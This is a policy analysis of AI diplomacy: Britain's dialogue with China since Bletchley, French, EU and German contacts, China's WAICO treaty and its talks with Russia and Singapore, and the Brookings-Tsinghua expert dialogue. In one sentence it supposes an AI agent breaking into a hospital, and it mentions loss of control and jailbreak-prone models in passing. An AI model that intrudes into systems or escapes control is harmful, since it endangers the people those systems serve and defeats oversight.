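Britain's AI talks with China began at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's decision to invite China divided his Conservative Party. That September, newspapers had reported that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He denied the accusation, and prosecutors later dropped the case. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, asked him to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control. Sunak replied that a serious AI strategy had to at least try to involve all the leading AI powers.

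In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024) calls the invitation "politically challenging but ultimately correct". He thinks Britain was well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing.

China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, to the UK summit. *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) reports that he told the opening session China wanted more communication about the safe use of AI and a fair international framework for governing it. On the second day, Sunak met a smaller group of governments and company heads. They agreed that governments should help test new models before release, but China was not part of the agreement.

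China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the EU. The declaration warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people deliberately misuse them or fail to control them. The signatories promised to study these risks together, write policies suited to their own circumstances and meet again. The declaration is not binding and sets no tests that models must pass.

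By signing the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, Beijing formally accepted that loss of control was a danger. People who were in Geneva six months later said Chinese officials there treated the danger as theoretical. One possible reason is that the science ministry represented China at Bletchley, while the Foreign Ministry's North American department led in Geneva. A simpler possibility is that signing the declaration did not require China to do anything.

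The summit led to an international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. Britain funded the report, and China nominated an expert to its advisory panel. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the Chinese company Zhipu AI signed voluntary safety commitments for developers. The Chinese government attended but did not sign the ministers' statement.

### How the UK-China dialogue began

In March 2025 Catherine West, a Foreign Office minister, told Parliament that British officials had been in regular contact with their Chinese counterparts on AI safety since the Bletchley summit (Parallel Parliament's *China* (2025)).

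Tsinghua University's institute for the international governance of AI (I-AIIG), in Beijing, has published accounts of some of this contact. Nicole Gregory, deputy director of the Foreign Office's international technology department, led a delegation there on 31 July 2024, according to I-AIIG's *Delegation from UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office Visits Institute for AI* (2024). On 14 January 2025 another British official, Chris Jones, attended a lunch at which Chinese researchers and officials discussed regulation, safety and ethics (I-AIIG (2025)).

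The British and Chinese foreign ministers, David Lammy and Wang Yi, met in London on 13 February 2025 for the tenth China-UK Strategic Dialogue. They agreed to work together more closely on AI and other subjects, according to CGTN's *China, UK strengthen ties on AI, climate and global issues* (2025). The China-Britain Business Council's *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Visits UK for 10th China-UK Strategic Dialogue* summarises the Chinese Foreign Ministry's list of results, which groups AI with financial services and clean energy and does not include a separate AI dialogue.

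It is unclear when the two governments decided to hold an AI dialogue. West's answer in March suggests that they had not yet decided, or were not ready to announce it. She listed the upcoming energy and climate dialogues, but on AI she mentioned only regular contact between officials.

### The meeting of 20 May 2025

The dialogue took place in Beijing on 20 May 2025. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, calls it the first between the two governments. The chairs were senior officials rather than ministers: Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, and Jones, by then director of the Foreign Office's international science and technology department.

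Sun brought officials from the National Development and Reform Commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. All four had also sent people to Geneva; the main difference was that a regional department led that delegation. Putting arms-control officials in charge suggests that Beijing saw the British talks as more about AI itself than about the general state of relations, although the same officials also handle much of China's AI diplomacy at the UN.

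Jones brought colleagues from the embassy, the Cabinet Office and the ministries responsible for science and for trade.

The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has one paragraph on what the two sides discussed. They exchanged views on the opportunities and challenges of AI and on their policies, and supported further exchanges and "practical cooperation". They also agreed to stay in touch about global governance, to advance the Global Digital Compact (a 2024 UN agreement on digital cooperation) and to help developing countries build their AI abilities.

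The ministry did not announce a joint text, a project or a date for another meeting. Safety appears only in the phrase "sound, safe, and orderly development", with no mention of biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Helping developing countries is a regular Chinese theme. Britain had no reason to object to it, but British governments do not usually emphasise it when they talk about AI risk.

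Britain had not published a readout when the newsletter described the meeting a few weeks later. The newsletter suggested that frontier safety might have been on the agenda, since British officials often raise it, but could not confirm this. The list of agreed points is therefore China's account, though it is believable because none of the points would embarrass London.

The British delegation also visited the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation in Beijing, on the same day to discuss AI development and governance (China Daily, 2025). Chinese officials wanted the contact to continue at a higher level. A few days earlier, China's ambassador in London, Zheng Zeguang, had said China would welcome a senior British delegation at its next AI conference in Shanghai (China Daily).

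### Was there a second round?

*China, UK hold AI dialogue, back closer governance coordination* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports a UK-China dialogue in Beijing on 20 May 2026, exactly a year after the first one. Sun and Jones again chaired it, the same departments attended, and the reported results are nearly identical.

The match is so close that someone may have reissued the 2025 statement with a new date. But MLex gives Jones a different job, director of technology and analysis, and a copy would have kept the old one. The timing also makes a second round plausible, because Foreign Secretary Yvette Cooper arrived in Beijing less than two weeks later. She told a business audience in Shenzhen on 3 June that "we have been having discussions about the potential for AI" (Birbeck (2026), in *Businesses welcome UK foreign secretary's south China visit*). I think the second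 round probably happened, which would mean that the dialogue is annual and that its published results changed very little in a year.

The Chinese and British accounts of Cooper's own talks differ, as such readouts usually do. In the Chinese account, she told Wang Yi on 2 June that Britain was willing to expand cooperation in trade, finance, energy, AI and climate change (ECNS's *China, UK pledge deeper cooperation at strategic dialogue in Beijing* (2026)). The summary of the Beijing meetings in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary completes landmark trip to China and India* lists Iran, Ukraine, Sudan and Ebola, but not AI. The British account mentions AI in connection with her visit to Shenzhen, where she looked at Chinese robots and argued for international standards and cooperation on AI safety and security.

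A month later, Cooper repeated the argument in stronger terms, warning that governments should not wait for an "AI Hiroshima" before agreeing on global rules (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*).

### What Starmer's visit added

Keir Starmer's visit to China in January 2026, the first by a British prime minister in eight years, produced nothing on AI that either government has documented. It did produce visa-free travel, a lower tariff on whisky and a pact against the trade in engines for smugglers' boats.

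When Xi met Starmer on 29 January, he proposed "joint research and commercial application" in AI, life sciences and clean energy, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer* (2026). Premier Li Qiang also named AI as an industry in which the two countries could cooperate (CBBC (2026)). The UK government's summary of the meeting with Xi, *PM meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2026), omits AI, as did Starmer when he reported to the House of Commons.

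The Business and Trade Committee's *Outcomes of the Prime Minister's Visit to China* (2026), a letter from a committee of MPs to ministers, also lists no agreement on AI. It names ten agreements, on subjects from organised crime to food safety. The committee had seen reports that the two governments did not plan to publish the full texts. *Starmer's China visit yields long list of positive outcomes* (Zhang, 2026) gives the Chinese count, which is twelve documents between the governments. Its list of dialogues to hold during the year covers strategy, finance and trade but not AI.

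The UK and China made more progress on cyber issues and nuclear risks than on AI. Starmer told MPs that he and Xi had agreed to "intensify dialogue on cyber issues" and had discussed how to reduce nuclear risks, according to the record of the debate on Parallel Parliament (2026). The two countries also agreed to resume a high-level security dialogue. Either the cyber or the security dialogue could take up AI-directed cyberattacks, which are probably more urgent for both governments than they were in May 2025.

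The visit also showed that the two governments want different things. Beijing talks about research and business, while London mostly talks about standards and safety. Both can call the result "cooperation on AI" without changing their positions.

### The AI Security Institute and the limits on sharing

Britain's strongest asset in technical talks is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, including some that American companies let it examine before release. It has had almost no public role in the talks with China. The institute is part of the science and technology department, so some of its staff may have been in Jones's delegation, but the Chinese readout does not name it.

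On the day Jones had lunch at Tsinghua, a member of the House of Lords asked about AI governance during a debate on Britain's financial dialogue with China. Spencer Livermore, a Treasury minister, replied later that month in the *FST letter on AI governance* (misdated 2024). He described the institute's links with similar institutes abroad and its April 2024 agreement with the American one, but mentioned no arrangement with China. He also cited a binding Council of Europe convention on AI and human rights, which Britain, the United States and the EU had signed in September 2024. They negotiated the convention without China, which also remains outside the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates.

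British security policy discourages anything more. In November 2025 the science minister, Lord Vallance, went to Beijing to agree on fields for joint research. The UK government's *UK to advance targeted science cooperation with China* lists four fields and adds that "other areas pose more risk": climate and environment, astronomy and planetary science, health, and agriculture and food. AI is not one of the four, but Xi proposed joint research on it about eleven weeks later.

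Times Higher Education's *Vallance targets 'mutually beneficial' research with China trip* lists several laws and rules that enforce this caution. They include export controls, the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, under which the government vets many foreign researchers in sensitive subjects, and the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers block takeovers. A government team also advises universities on risky partnerships and has dealt with more than 155 institutions since March 2022.

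British university scientists, however, have been working more with Chinese partners while the government has kept its distance. The British Council found that 24 per cent of Britain's international AI research collaborations were with Chinese partners, up from 18 per cent in 2018 (Times Higher Education, *Quarter of UK's AI research collaborations done with China*, 2025). Much of this work presumably has little to do with safety, but it means that British and Chinese researchers already know one another, which would help if the governments ever wanted them to compare tests.

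In 2024, Singer warned that technical exchanges could accidentally improve Chinese models, but he suggested three ideas from a statement by Western and Chinese scientists that he thought carried little of that risk. Governments could agree on how their safety authorities would contact each other in an emergency, set a level of danger at which developers must stop, and fund independent research on ways to verify a developer's safety tests. None of the three has appeared in a published result of the UK-China talks. The first would have been the easiest, and Washington and Beijing have since agreed in principle to something similar.

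### British criticism and the government's answer

Since 2023 British critics have mostly attacked the wider relationship with China, of which AI is a small part. When Starmer reported to the Commons on his trip to China on 2 February 2026, the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, said she had no objection to engaging with China, only to his "supine and short-termist approach". She said he had brought back almost nothing while Chinese spying and cyberattacks continued. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, said Starmer was right to go but had negotiated from weakness, and asked whether he had challenged Xi over reports that China had hacked the phones of Downing Street officials for years.

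These complaints matter for AI because hacking is now one of frontier models' main strengths. If China has been breaking into British officials' phones, the British government has a reason to be careful what it tells Chinese officials about models that find software flaws.

Starmer replied that refusing to engage would be "a dereliction of duty", that Britain could protect itself while cooperating, and that leaders can influence China only by talking to it. In Beijing, Cooper similarly accused her opponents of a "cancel culture" in foreign policy. Lloyd's *Cooper dismisses 'cancel culture' foreign policy on visit to China* reports that Cooper's delegation travelled with disposable phones because of the risk of espionage.

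The more telling criticism came from Liam Byrne, a Labour colleague of Starmer's who chairs the Business and Trade Committee. He asked the government to publish a China strategy that explains what is off limits, and Starmer referred him to an earlier speech. The chance to speak to China directly is a fair argument for holding talks, but it doesn't help Parliament judge them. On AI, MPs have had only a few sentences from ministers and a Chinese readout to judge by.

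Zheng, the Chinese ambassador, made the opposite complaint to Badenoch's. Just before the 2025 dialogue, he warned that some people in Britain were stretching the idea of national security too far and getting in the way of scientific exchange.

### France, the European Union and Germany

President Emmanuel Macron and Xi issued a joint declaration on AI in Paris on 6 May 2024, eight days before the US-China meeting in Geneva. The Americans did not seek a similar declaration from China. Macron and Xi said they wanted AI to be safe and trustworthy, recognised its benefits and risks, and supported a central role for the UN. They also invited each other to their upcoming AI conferences.

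Only the invitation to Paris had a visible result. Xi sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the AI Action Summit that Macron hosted there in February 2025. Zhang was more senior than the representative China had sent to Bletchley. China also signed the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, along with France, India and dozens of others. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government said the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

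China signed the Paris statement and Britain did not, an odd reversal of Bletchley, where Britain had persuaded China to sign. Signatures alone should not be counted as progress on safety, since the Paris text contained much less about catastrophic risk than the Bletchley one, which probably made it easier for China to accept.

The European Union discusses AI with China in a High-level Digital Dialogue, which also covers data, online platforms and the safety of goods sold online. The first two rounds were in September 2020 and September 2023. European Commission Vice-President Věra Jourová met Zhang Guoqing at the second round, in Beijing. Neither round produced a joint text on AI.

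The EU needs an AI dialogue with China less than Britain does, because its AI Act applies to any company that offers a model on the European market. Chinese developers that want European customers have to meet the Act's requirements even without talks. But the Act does not cover what Chinese laboratories do inside China, so a dialogue would have to help there.

Germany's closest equivalent is a declaration of intent on automated and connected driving, which it signed with China in April 2024 during Chancellor Olaf Scholz's visit to Beijing. German carmakers test and sell such vehicles in China and need to know what they may do with the data. This is useful industrial cooperation on a product that contains AI, but it isn't a dialogue about the risks of AI.

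Britain, France and Germany coordinate to some extent. Starmer told MPs that he, Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had discussed in advance how each would approach his visit to China, and that they would compare results afterwards. He did not say that AI was part of this.

| Partner | Format and frequency | What can be checked | Statements of goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Dialogue between senior officials in May 2025, probably again in May 2026 | China's signature at Bletchley; its expert on the scientific report's panel; the 2025 meeting | Support for "practical cooperation" and contact on global governance |
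| France | One declaration by the presidents, May 2024 | The text; China's attendance and signature in Paris in February 2025 | Shared support for trustworthy AI and the UN |
| European Union | Digital dialogue, with rounds in 2020 and 2023 | The two meetings | Exchanges of views on AI rules |
| Germany | Industrial cooperation from April 2024 | The declaration of intent on automated driving | A wish for closer work on connected cars |

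### Do lower stakes keep the talks going?

European governments find it easier to talk to China about AI partly because they are not its main competitors in the field. The Geneva talks became a dispute about American chip controls, which Britain can't lift. Xi asked Starmer for something much milder, that Britain treat Chinese companies fairly. Neither side in the British talks has to worry that a safety concession will decide who leads the world in AI, so neither has much reason to walk out.

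Domestic politics also explains some of it. The 2025 dialogue came after Labour took power in 2024 and set out to repair relations with China, and it might not have happened under a government that wanted distance. But Sunak invited China to Bletchley when relations were bad and his own party objected, so the UK government seems to have been willing to treat AI as a special case even before relations improved.

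The same low stakes limit what the talks can do. Most of the models that worry Beijing belong to American companies, and even London-based Google DeepMind has an American owner. If an American agent broke into a Chinese hospital, British diplomats could pass on a message but could not order anyone to switch it off. Britain does have its institute's knowledge of how to test models, but that is what it is least free to share, because of its own security rules and because American companies would be unlikely to give the institute early access if they thought the results might reach Beijing.

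Washington can also discourage other governments from talking to China. Davey told the Commons that Donald Trump was threatening Britain with tariffs just because Starmer had gone to China.

AI Safety in China suggested in 2025 that the British dialogue could keep a channel open between China and the major Western countries while the US-China talks were stalled. It may have done so, but there is no public evidence that anything said in Beijing in May 2025 reached the Americans or helped them a year later. The trade negotiations and the alarm over Claude Mythos explain the restart of the US-China talks well enough without the British dialogue.

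European governments have had the most success in getting China to sign joint texts, as it did at Bletchley and in Paris. They could try the same with nuclear weapons. Britain and France have already promised to keep decisions to use them under human control, as China did in Lima. A one-sentence joint statement by the three countries would therefore require no new concession, and anyone could check whether they had issued it.

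## What have China's AI talks with Russia, Singapore and developing countries produced?

China's AI diplomacy outside the West has mainly produced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. It had 38 founding members by November 2026, including Russia and many developing countries, but was not yet fully operating. China has also consulted Russia on military AI and Singapore on digital policy. The published results of all these talks are mostly about who gets to use AI and who writes its rules, with little about the extreme risks that the Americans went to Geneva to discuss.

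### What China wants from these talks

Xi put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative calls on governments to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to keep AI under human control. But in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), SESEC, a European standards office in China, identifies two other principles as the groundwork for WAICO: governments should respect each country's sovereignty over how it uses AI, and they should develop AI as a global public good under the UN so that poorer countries can catch up.

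In Geneva, the Americans asked what a dangerous model might do and how to prevent it. The Chinese initiative also treats lack of access to advanced AI as a danger. Veronika Blablová, a researcher quoted in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), says WAICO frames safety and governance as a matter of distributing capabilities to states that lack them. The emphasis on sovereignty also leaves little room for common safety limits or outside inspectors.

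"Human control" may mean different things in Beijing and Washington. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that in China it effectively means control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration. China's concern about runaway systems can still be sincere, since a party that wants to control AI has good reason to fear losing control of it.

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a thirteen-point action plan on AI governance in Shanghai and proposed WAICO, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Xi promoted the proposal at that year's APEC summit. The United States skipped the leaders' part of the summit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

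In these talks, as in those with Washington and London, China wants the UN to lead on governing AI. That suits Beijing because developing countries, many of which share its priorities, have a large majority in the General Assembly.

Yet WAICO is not a UN body. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) describes it as running alongside the UN process, which had held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva ten days before the signing. China says WAICO will support the UN. Secretary-General António Guterres seemed to accept this when he called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

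### What the WAICO treaty says

Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Foreign Minister Wang Yi signing for China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026)). SESEC lists eight more that had joined by early August:

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, Myanmar, Uzbekistan, Malaysia, Kazakhstan, Cambodia, Tajikistan, Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Oman | Vietnam, Iran, Brunei |
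| Africa | Ethiopia, South Africa, Kenya, Algeria, Mozambique, Cameroon, Zambia, Senegal, Congo (Brazzaville), Lesotho | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

On 3 November, an official at China's planning agency put the total at 38, Yicai reported. SESEC's list does not include India, Nigeria or any major Western democracy.

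Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, explains the treaty article by article. The treaty gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding international cooperation, narrowing the gap in access, and addressing risks together. The organisation will pursue them by matching countries that need AI products with countries that supply them, helping train people, encouraging open-source development, and aligning its members' strategies, rules and technical standards. Its listed functions do not include testing dangerous models or reporting incidents. The treaty restricts WAICO to civilian AI.

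A Council of all the members makes decisions, and a Secretariat carries them out. At least two-thirds of the members must attend a Council meeting. They try to reach consensus but can otherwise decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, so these rules do not give China a veto. China is more likely to gain influence by hosting the organisation and funding it, because the treaty allows contributions from governments, companies and individuals on top of members' annual dues. The Council must approve these contributions, which may not distort the organisation's purposes.

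The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. Magliveras sees a risk in this low number, because two countries would be a quorum in a three-member organisation and could make its first decisions by themselves. Any state may join, but the organisation could stay very small if signatories are slow to ratify.

China ratified the agreement first. According to Xinhua, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said on 9 November that this showed China's commitment to getting the organisation running. Russia followed, and Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a decree accepting the agreement. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives 26 November as the day the agreement takes effect, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it is unclear whether a third country has ratified and the treaty is in force.

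The members have apparently begun to meet anyway. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes a "first summit" in Beijing. Iranian officials proposed a department for AI ethics there and said some members liked the idea. They also called for affordable access to computing power and models, and condemned sanctions. One of the Iranians urged the members to resist the military use of AI, although the treaty puts military use outside the organisation's remit. The article reports no decisions from the meeting.

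### Russia

On 16 May 2024, two days after the Geneva meeting, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Beijing that included a passage on AI. Russia welcomed China's 2023 initiative. The two governments agreed to consult regularly on AI and open-source technology and to coordinate their positions in international bodies. They also objected to countries using technological monopolies and sanctions to hold back AI development elsewhere, plainly a complaint about the United States.

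China and Russia clearly coordinate on AI. Russia was among the first countries to sign the WAICO treaty and to accept it. Both countries also belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group. Its leaders agreed to strengthen "coordination of development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards" for AI, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. The WAICO treaty and the Chinese planning official's November remarks contain almost the same phrase. The leaders also promised investment in AI projects, but on a voluntary basis.

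China and Russia held consultations on military AI in Moscow in November 2025, but neither is known to have accepted a limit on its own weapons as a result. Nor have they publicly issued a joint statement like the one Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024, which said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Russian Foreign Ministry spokesperson Maria Zakharova has described AI as an additional area of cooperation with Beijing, Vesti.ru reports. So far, the visible cooperation has been diplomatic. The two governments have supported each other's texts, but they have not published a joint safety test, a procedure for reporting accidents or an account of how either keeps people in control of military systems. They may share more in private, since military partners have good reasons not to publish such information.

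### Singapore

Singapore's talks with China are more practical. Their main forum is the Digital Policy Dialogue, which Premier Li and Singapore's then prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, agreed in April 2023 to set up. *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy*, a statement from Singapore's digital ministry (MDDI), names China's National Development and Reform Commission as the original partner. The National Data Administration, a newer agency, has since represented China.

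China and Singapore held their first Digital Policy Dialogue in June 2024. They discussed how companies could send data across borders, according to Xinhua's *China, Singapore to strengthen bilateral digital cooperation*. They also discussed contacts between research institutions on AI governance, to help each country better understand the other's rules, according to the Singaporean account, MDDI's *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue*.

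Chinese and Singaporean officials met again in Chongqing on 28 September 2025. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*, Tan (2025) emphasised trade, investment and the growing importance of rules on data flows. Companies with offices in both countries benefit if officials agree on which data they may transfer. The talks have been of some use to businesses, but AI governance is only one item on a commercial agenda, and neither government has announced joint work on frontier models.

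Singapore also works closely with the United States. It belongs to the international network of testing institutes, and in December 2025 it became a founding signatory of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. China later invited Singapore to join WAICO.

Josephine Teo, the digital minister, told Parliament on 9 September 2026 that the government was considering the invitation to join WAICO. She said the decision would depend on WAICO's objectives, its fit with Singapore's existing commitments, and the national interest (The Straits Times, *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*, 2026). She called one-to-one comparisons of the two initiatives "less meaningful" than Singapore's overall relationship with each partner. Singapore is not known to have decided since.

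Teo also told parliament that it was still hard to know which standards bodies would matter most, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Most companies in Singapore do business abroad, so the government wants compatible standards. This gives Singapore good reason to talk to both powers and delay choosing between their organisations.

On 26 September, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested to the UN General Assembly that governments consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that sets principles and creates institutions. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* reports that he named three dangers: loss of control over autonomous systems, misuse to create biological or other weapons of mass destruction, and political and economic disruption. He wanted rigorous testing before release and clear limits on what autonomous systems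 can do.

Balakrishnan's proposal combines the American agenda in Geneva with China's preference for the UN. He also said that a lasting arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, not only those with the most advanced models. That would appeal to many WAICO members. But the proposal is one country's suggestion, and the Trump administration opposes global regulation.

### What China offered in Shanghai

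The 2026 World AI Conference opened in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators described the result as AI partnerships with 28 nations. Twenty-eight countries signed the WAICO agreement with China, so the partnerships are apparently that one treaty rather than 28 separate deals.

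Xi's most specific offer was roughly 5,000 training places for people from developing countries. Chatham House says China plans to provide them through cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) and BRICS, a club of large emerging economies. Xi also promised an AI system to warn of dangerous weather. China's planning agency published a collection of successful AI applications from more than 20 countries and an action plan covering eight areas, including computing power and security.

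The training places, the centres and the weather system are so far known only from announcements. It is not clear how many people have started a course, what the courses teach or who pays for travel. In November the planning agency was still promising practical results "as soon as possible". Four months is a short time to set up training on several continents, so the lack of results is not yet strong evidence against the plan.

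Chinese companies have already released open-weight AI models. A university in Kenya or a ministry in Laos can download one, adapt it to a local language and run it on its own computers without asking Beijing. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues thought China had done more to build other countries' AI abilities through these releases than through diplomatic promises. Much of the credit belongs to companies that wanted customers, and the models would probably exist without WAICO.

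This supply may not last. Quartz reported in July that Chinese authorities had discussed curbing foreign access to the country's most capable models, although laboratory leaders told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close them. Low revenue could also limit the supply. Alicia García Herrero, the Natixis economist, told CEIAS that a company that gives away its model's weights cannot charge much for the model, and fierce competition is already cutting Chinese developers' profits.

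Wider use of Chinese models also spreads any safety defects they have. Blablová cites studies in which some leading Chinese models were easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones. She suggests that WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing. This would help reduce extreme risks, and the treaty's wording on safe AI would allow it, but WAICO has not announced such a programme.

### Meeting a demand or building a bloc?

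Developing countries want what China is offering. Before the UN dialogue in July, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues write that governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The UN's scientific panel found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, leaving about 10 per cent for all other countries.

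Partner governments have given similar reasons for joining. Iran's diplomats cite sanctions and access. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, praised China's leadership and said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping AI. Guterres, who represents no member state, said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Tsinghua CISS (2026) makes the same argument on China's behalf, presenting WAICO as a way to give developing countries more influence.

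American policy has made the Chinese offer more attractive. When Washington abruptly restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models in June, other governments saw that they could lose access to an American product within days. Blablová thinks China may now look like the steadier partner. Tanner and colleagues report that many countries in Pax Silica want reassurance that they will keep access to American models.

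The other interpretation is that China is gathering supporters. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, told CEIAS that WAICO could be useful to Beijing without replacing existing bodies. It could make state control of information seem normal by training officials and setting technical standards, and its members could then defend that approach elsewhere. Blablová also expects it to give China a permanent group of supporters for its positions at the UN. Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* reports that academics have compared WAICO with the Belt and Road, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad.

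China and the United States have also pressured other governments. According to The Straits Times, the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN countries heavily and offered them "exclusive privileges". Reuters reported that Washington was preparing to warn a dozen countries that joining the Chinese framework would exclude them from Pax Silica.

But the members do not behave much like a bloc. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement three weeks after joining Pax Silica. Kenya belongs to both WAICO and the network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates. Five ASEAN members signed on the first day and the others did not. The Business Times' *What the new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization means for businesses* attributes this split to different needs and technology partners rather than political alignment. Vietnam and Brunei signed on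 31 July, along with Iran, Sudan and Togo, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

Experts in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues said WAICO had so far been more an exercise in optics than a source of clear commitments, and that few African countries had taken part. In fact, ten of the first 29 signatories were African, but the experts' point about commitments is sound. A government can sign, send officials to a course and keep buying American chips, so membership is weak evidence of loyalty to China.

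In November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join WAICO too, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The invitation carried little risk for Beijing, since the Trump administration was very unlikely to accept. The UN dialogue's second meeting, in New York in May 2027, will be a better test of Caster's warning, which will look much stronger if WAICO's members arrive with a common text that China drafted. If they instead ask for computing power from whoever will supply it, WAICO will look more like a place where countries look for AI suppliers.

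## What have the unofficial dialogues achieved?

Unofficial dialogues kept American and Chinese experts talking about AI during the two years when their governments held no AI talks. The experts have compared definitions, practised responding to crises and signed joint warnings, and some of their ideas resemble what the governments later agreed. There is much less evidence that either government acted because of the dialogues.

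### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The track-two dialogue on AI and national security between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) grew out of a conference that Tsinghua hosted in July 2019. Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, recalls that Brookings approached Fu Ying, then the centre's chair, after a session on AI (*How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, Brookings, 2025, transcript of a public discussion among participants). The first round took place that October.

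Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, says its founders feared an arms race. AlphaGo had recently beaten the best human Go players, people in Washington and Beijing were talking about a race, and the two sides had few ways to explain their intentions to each other. The founders began with just the US and China because they believed that norms against nuclear proliferation had started between the superpowers and then spread to the rest of the world.

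The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). They met in third countries, and by video during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, an undersecretary of defense under Biden, was leading the American team in early 2025. Xiao draws on a pool of more than 20 Chinese specialists. The Minderoo Foundation, founded by the Australian mining magnate Andrew Forrest, and the Berggruen Institute have paid for the meetings.

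The teams published nothing for the first few years, which Meserole thinks helped people trust each other. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail, which he considers among the most useful things they did. If American officers believe that Chinese developers don't understand the dangers of military AI, they can argue that waiting for safety tests would only let China get ahead, and Chinese officers can say the same about the Americans. A memo showing that the other side understands the dangers weakens that argument. Meserole believes the memos had this effect, but he doesn't name any programme that either military slowed down.

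Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote many of the scenarios that the teams used in exercises. The early ones were short hypotheticals, such as an AI-enabled weapon going off by accident. Later, Americans and Chinese played on the same teams and tried to stop an AI system's mistake from escalating a conventional war. Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had made the mistake, which removed the temptation for players to defend their own side. The Chinese team wrote scenarios too, and she found that each team's choices showed what it feared most.

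The dialogue's best-known product is a pair of glossaries, though China Daily calls it a "shared" glossary. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) contains the American experts' definitions, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) contains the Chinese experts' definitions. The teams wanted to find out where they were using the same word for different things, not to find wording that both could accept.

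The first six terms the experts discussed, in Munich in February 2024, were all military, such as "lethality" and "autonomous weapons systems". Three months later, officials in Geneva talked past each other about runaway AI, but the experts didn't turn to risk terms until their twelfth round, in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms at that round, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

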